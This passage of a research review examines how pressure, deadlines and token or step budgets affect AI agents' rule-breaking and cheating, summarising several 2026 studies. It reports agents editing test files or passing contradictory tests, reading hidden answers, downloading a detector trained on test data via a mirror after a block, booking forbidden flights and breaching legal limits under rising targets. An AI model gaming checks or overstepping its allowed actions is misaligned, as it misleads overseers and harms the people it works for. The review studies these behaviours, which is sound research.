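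A model may also treat a sentence about pressure as a hint about the answer the user wants. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven models to choose between a small sum of money today and a larger one later, and used the choices to estimate how steeply each model discounts the future. A sentence about being under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model takes the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

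### Deadlines that belong to the user

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, define "agentic pressure" as the tension that builds when an agent can no longer finish its task within the rules. They list three sources: scarce time, steps or money; obstacles such as failing tools; and social pressure, such as a user who stresses the task's urgency. Only limits on the agent's own resources count as efficiency pressure.

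The 1,000 test cases came from three existing benchmarks (travel planning, web browsing and tool use), which were adapted for the study, and some added medical scenarios. In each case, the agent had a goal that was hard or impossible to reach without breaking a strict rule. In one, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, and a rule forbade air travel. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, so it decided to book a flight "as an exception". In a version without the urgent wording, the agent ran into the same problem but declined to break the rule.

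Jiang and Tang report the share of applicable rules an agent followed at each step, averaged over the run. The table shows the remainder, which is the share of rule checks that failed, and the share of runs that succeeded. An agent could succeed by breaking a rule or by properly explaining that the task was impossible.

| Model | Checks failed, low pressure | Checks failed, high pressure | Success, low to high pressure |
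|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 67.8% | 13.1% to 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 67.2% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9% | 60.3% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.2% | 66.3% to 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 45.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% |

All five models failed more checks under high pressure. The models are old, and three of them failed most checks even under low pressure, so some failures reflect a lack of skill. Jiang and Tang think the smallest model mostly forgot the rules. They argue that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, but Gemini broke many more rules and succeeded less often.

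The study provides little evidence about efficiency pressure. In the Tokyo case, the traveller has a deadline, but the agent can take any number of steps to plan the trip. Booking a flight doesn't shorten the run either, since the agent could stop sooner by reporting that no train arrives in time. Other cases involve failing tools or emotional users, and the published figures combine all the cases.

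Jiang and Tang also used a separate call to the model to condense urgent messages and tool errors into a neutral summary before the planning agent saw them. This filter reduced the rise in failed checks from 22.4 to 12.5 points for Gemini, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 points for GPT-4o. Alarming wording therefore seems to explain some of the effect, but much of it remains when the agent sees only the conflict between the goal and the rule.

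In an earlier trial, agents followed fewer of the rules when travel-planning runs were extended to more than 50 steps. Longer runs have risks of their own, which a length penalty might reduce.

### Contradictory tests, past failures and threats

Ozer and Nti's second study measured cheating directly. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as converting a Roman numeral, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification could not pass all five, as in ImpossibleBench. In the prompt, they told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

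An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file, or if its final program passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the originals. Five models attempted every task under three conditions: no added pressure, a history of repeated failure and criticism, and a threat of shutdown. They attempted each condition with and without a warning that a human auditor would review every file change, for a total of 600 runs.

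Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The table shows how these three models' rates changed with the pressure.

| Pressure in the prompt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

The researchers had committed in advance to testing both kinds of pressure together. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by an estimated 76%, but the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests (*p* = 0.093). The auditor warning's effect was not significant either. It lowered GPT-5.6's rate from 97% to 75% and barely changed the other two models' rates. Ozer and Nti separated failure from threats only after seeing the data, so the jump to 86% is promising but needs to be tested in a new experiment.

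Ozer and Nti's result conflicts somewhat with Ghosh's finding that agents that cheated had not failed more times in a row than agents that didn't cheat. Ghosh counted real failures during the run, whereas Ozer and Nti added the failure history as an experimental condition. The results may differ because models respond more to criticism than to a failing test.

Neither condition gives the agent a reason to prefer a shorter run, so neither is efficiency pressure. Time pressure appears only in Ozer and Nti's first study, as one step on a five-step scale that ended with a threat of shutdown. The study asked models what they would do in workplace dilemmas. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When asked to imagine human impulses, they chose the shortcut in 64 of 700, and each step up the scale raised the odds by 40%. But GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in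 200 dilemmas and then cheated in most of its coding runs, so these answers are poor evidence of how an agent would behave near a deadline.

Instructions had a much larger effect than pressure. Ozer and Nti added a short passage telling the agent to put the specification above a contradictory test, leave that test failing and report it. They ran this version on seven models, five of which had cheated before, and found no cheating in 280 runs, with or without a history of failure. The set-up can also matter more than pressure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study but cheated on 43% of Ghosh's tasks with a wrong expected value, a gap more than twice the size of the largest effect of pressure that Ozer and Nti found.

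### Targets that no honest agent can meet

Agents also break rules when nobody asks them to, so a violation rate under pressure means little unless it is compared with the rate without pressure. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models in simulated economic jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. In 258 of their 828 cases, the agent had a performance goal but nobody asked or pressed it to break a rule. Between 10.1% and 29.5% of actions in these cases still broke one, depending on the model.

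That base rate still reflects some pressure, because the goal itself can conflict with the rule. When given only a target for investment returns, two models exceeded a legal limit on risky holdings more than 90% of the time. All eight models refused when a user explicitly asked them to breach the same limit.

Ling and colleagues then ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. In matched runs with a fixed target, no agent broke the rule in either job below. The table shows the eight models' average violation rate in the runs with a rising target.

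| Periods | Investment limit broken | Minimum wage broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 to 20 | 87.5% | 0% |
| 21 to 30 | 84.0% | 43.8% |

Violations began only when the agent could no longer meet the target legally. In the wage-setting job, for instance, the last target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Even then, three of the eight models kept paying the legal wage.

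This is pressure to reach a target, with no limit on how much work the agent does. But a wage target below the legal minimum resembles a step limit too low for honest work. If the resemblance holds, a budget with some slack would cause little cheating, and one too small for honest work might cause a lot. Studies of budgets should therefore report how much honest work fits inside them.

### Running short of guesses or tokens

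*Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closest to testing a hard budget. It made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. The agent could cheat by reading the answer from a hidden file or by exploiting a bug that accepted short words and filled in the missing letters correctly. Across five models, cheating generally rose as the number of allowed guesses fell.

It also generally rose in two other puzzles, which the researchers made harder by adding disks to a tower or shuffling tiles more thoroughly. A tighter limit may therefore matter mainly because, like any increase in difficulty, it makes honest success less likely. The evidence is thin, with ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty.

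The agent could presumably cheat by reading the hidden file without using up a guess. Looking for an exploit does use tokens, however. The models cheated less when the exploit was harder to find, and a tight token budget might also reduce cheating.

Threats had little effect on the cheating rate here as well. The researchers told some agents they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and told others they would be replaced if they failed. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the harsher prompts.

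*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents are no longer cut off for exceeding a token budget, but it measured the quality of their work, not cheating. The agents had to process millions of items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens and ten hours. That isn't enough to send every item to a large language model, so the agents had to build something that uses less of the budget, such as a small model or a program.

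The budget cut off 21 of the 60 runs, and eight of those had not delivered the required output. The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the budget still in the prompt but without the cut-off. Some results improved greatly, such as Claude Opus 5's average score on detecting AI-written text, which rose from 0.71 to 0.93 (0.5 is chance). But agents still did worse than the same model answering items one at a time in 47 of the 60 runs, down from 48 before the repeats replaced the runs that had been cut off.

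Much of the poor work was unrelated to scarcity. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of millions of items, saw the first 49, ignored a warning that there were more, and declared the task complete with about 99% of its tokens left.

Sonthalia and colleagues also checked whether agents had obtained the hidden answers or a model trained on them. They found one case in the 60 original runs and none in the 21 repeats. In that case, the agent found its usual download site blocked and used a mirror site to knowingly download a detector trained partly on the test data. One case is far too few to show whether the cut-off affected cheating, but the runs do show that most agents under a tight, clearly stated budget didn't take this shortcut.

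Agents may not notice that they are short of tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues found in *BAGEN* (2026) that agents underestimate how much budget they still need more often than they overestimate it, and an agent that expects to finish within budget has no reason to hurry.

### Less room to think

A reasoning-effort setting is a more direct form of efficiency pressure, because a low setting makes the model think less before it acts. Low effort would probably increase cheating if models cheat by reflex and stop when they think it over, but reduce it if they have to work out how to cheat.

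*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared effort levels across eight situations that give a model an incentive to cheat. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by logging an invalid sale. In another, the agent must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the grader checks only that every answer has the right format. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000.

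All six models cheated more at high effort than at low effort. The difference was clearest for OpenAI's models, and the margins of error overlapped for three of the six. If too little thinking made models cheat, we would expect more cheating at low effort.

However, every model cheated less at higher effort in at least one situation. For example, more reasoning made the Claude models less likely to log an invalid sale, but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning off as at any other setting. A little reasoning may be enough to keep a model from cheating reflexively, while more gives it time to find a loophole.

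Skill could explain part of the pattern. In the coding situations, a model counted as cheating only if its program passed every test, including a faulty one. A model at low effort might fail to write a working program and so appear honest. Low effort also limits how much a model thinks but not how many actions it can take, so the result doesn't show how agents respond when they are short of steps.

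Training had a clearer effect than the effort setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning on reasoning and one from after. The later version cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the training also changed much else, including the models' ability to carry out an exploit. Still, it suggests that training can strongly affect a model's behavior even when prompting has only a weak effect.

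### From prompts to training

None of these experiments trained a model under time or money limits, so any conclusion about training is an inference. If such limits make a model try exploits more often, training under them would produce more exploits for the reward to reinforce. With eight attempts per group, for example, doubling the cheating rate from 1% to 2% of attempts would raise the share of groups containing an exploit from about 8% to about 15%.

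A hard budget can also widen the exploit's lead over honest work, as in the earlier invented example, where the lead grew from 0.35 to 0.75. In Geodesic's toy model, that increase and a doubled rate of cheating would together make the initial push towards the exploit about four times as strong.

The first half of this argument requires the limit to be in the model's input. A length penalty is part of the reward, which the model isn't normally shown during an attempt, so an unstated penalty can't put it under pressure as it works and can only favour short attempts afterwards. The inference applies best to training that states the limit, as when Lamb and colleagues told agents their remaining budget in each message.

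The evidence that scarcity raises cheating is also weak. Cheating rose when Wordle agents had fewer guesses, but it generally fell when models had less room to think. The clearest increase in Ozer and Nti's study came from a history of failure. Failures accumulate in long runs, so a hard budget might prevent some cheating by ending those runs early. It would do little about agents like those in Ghosh's tests, where the median cheat came at the fourth turn.
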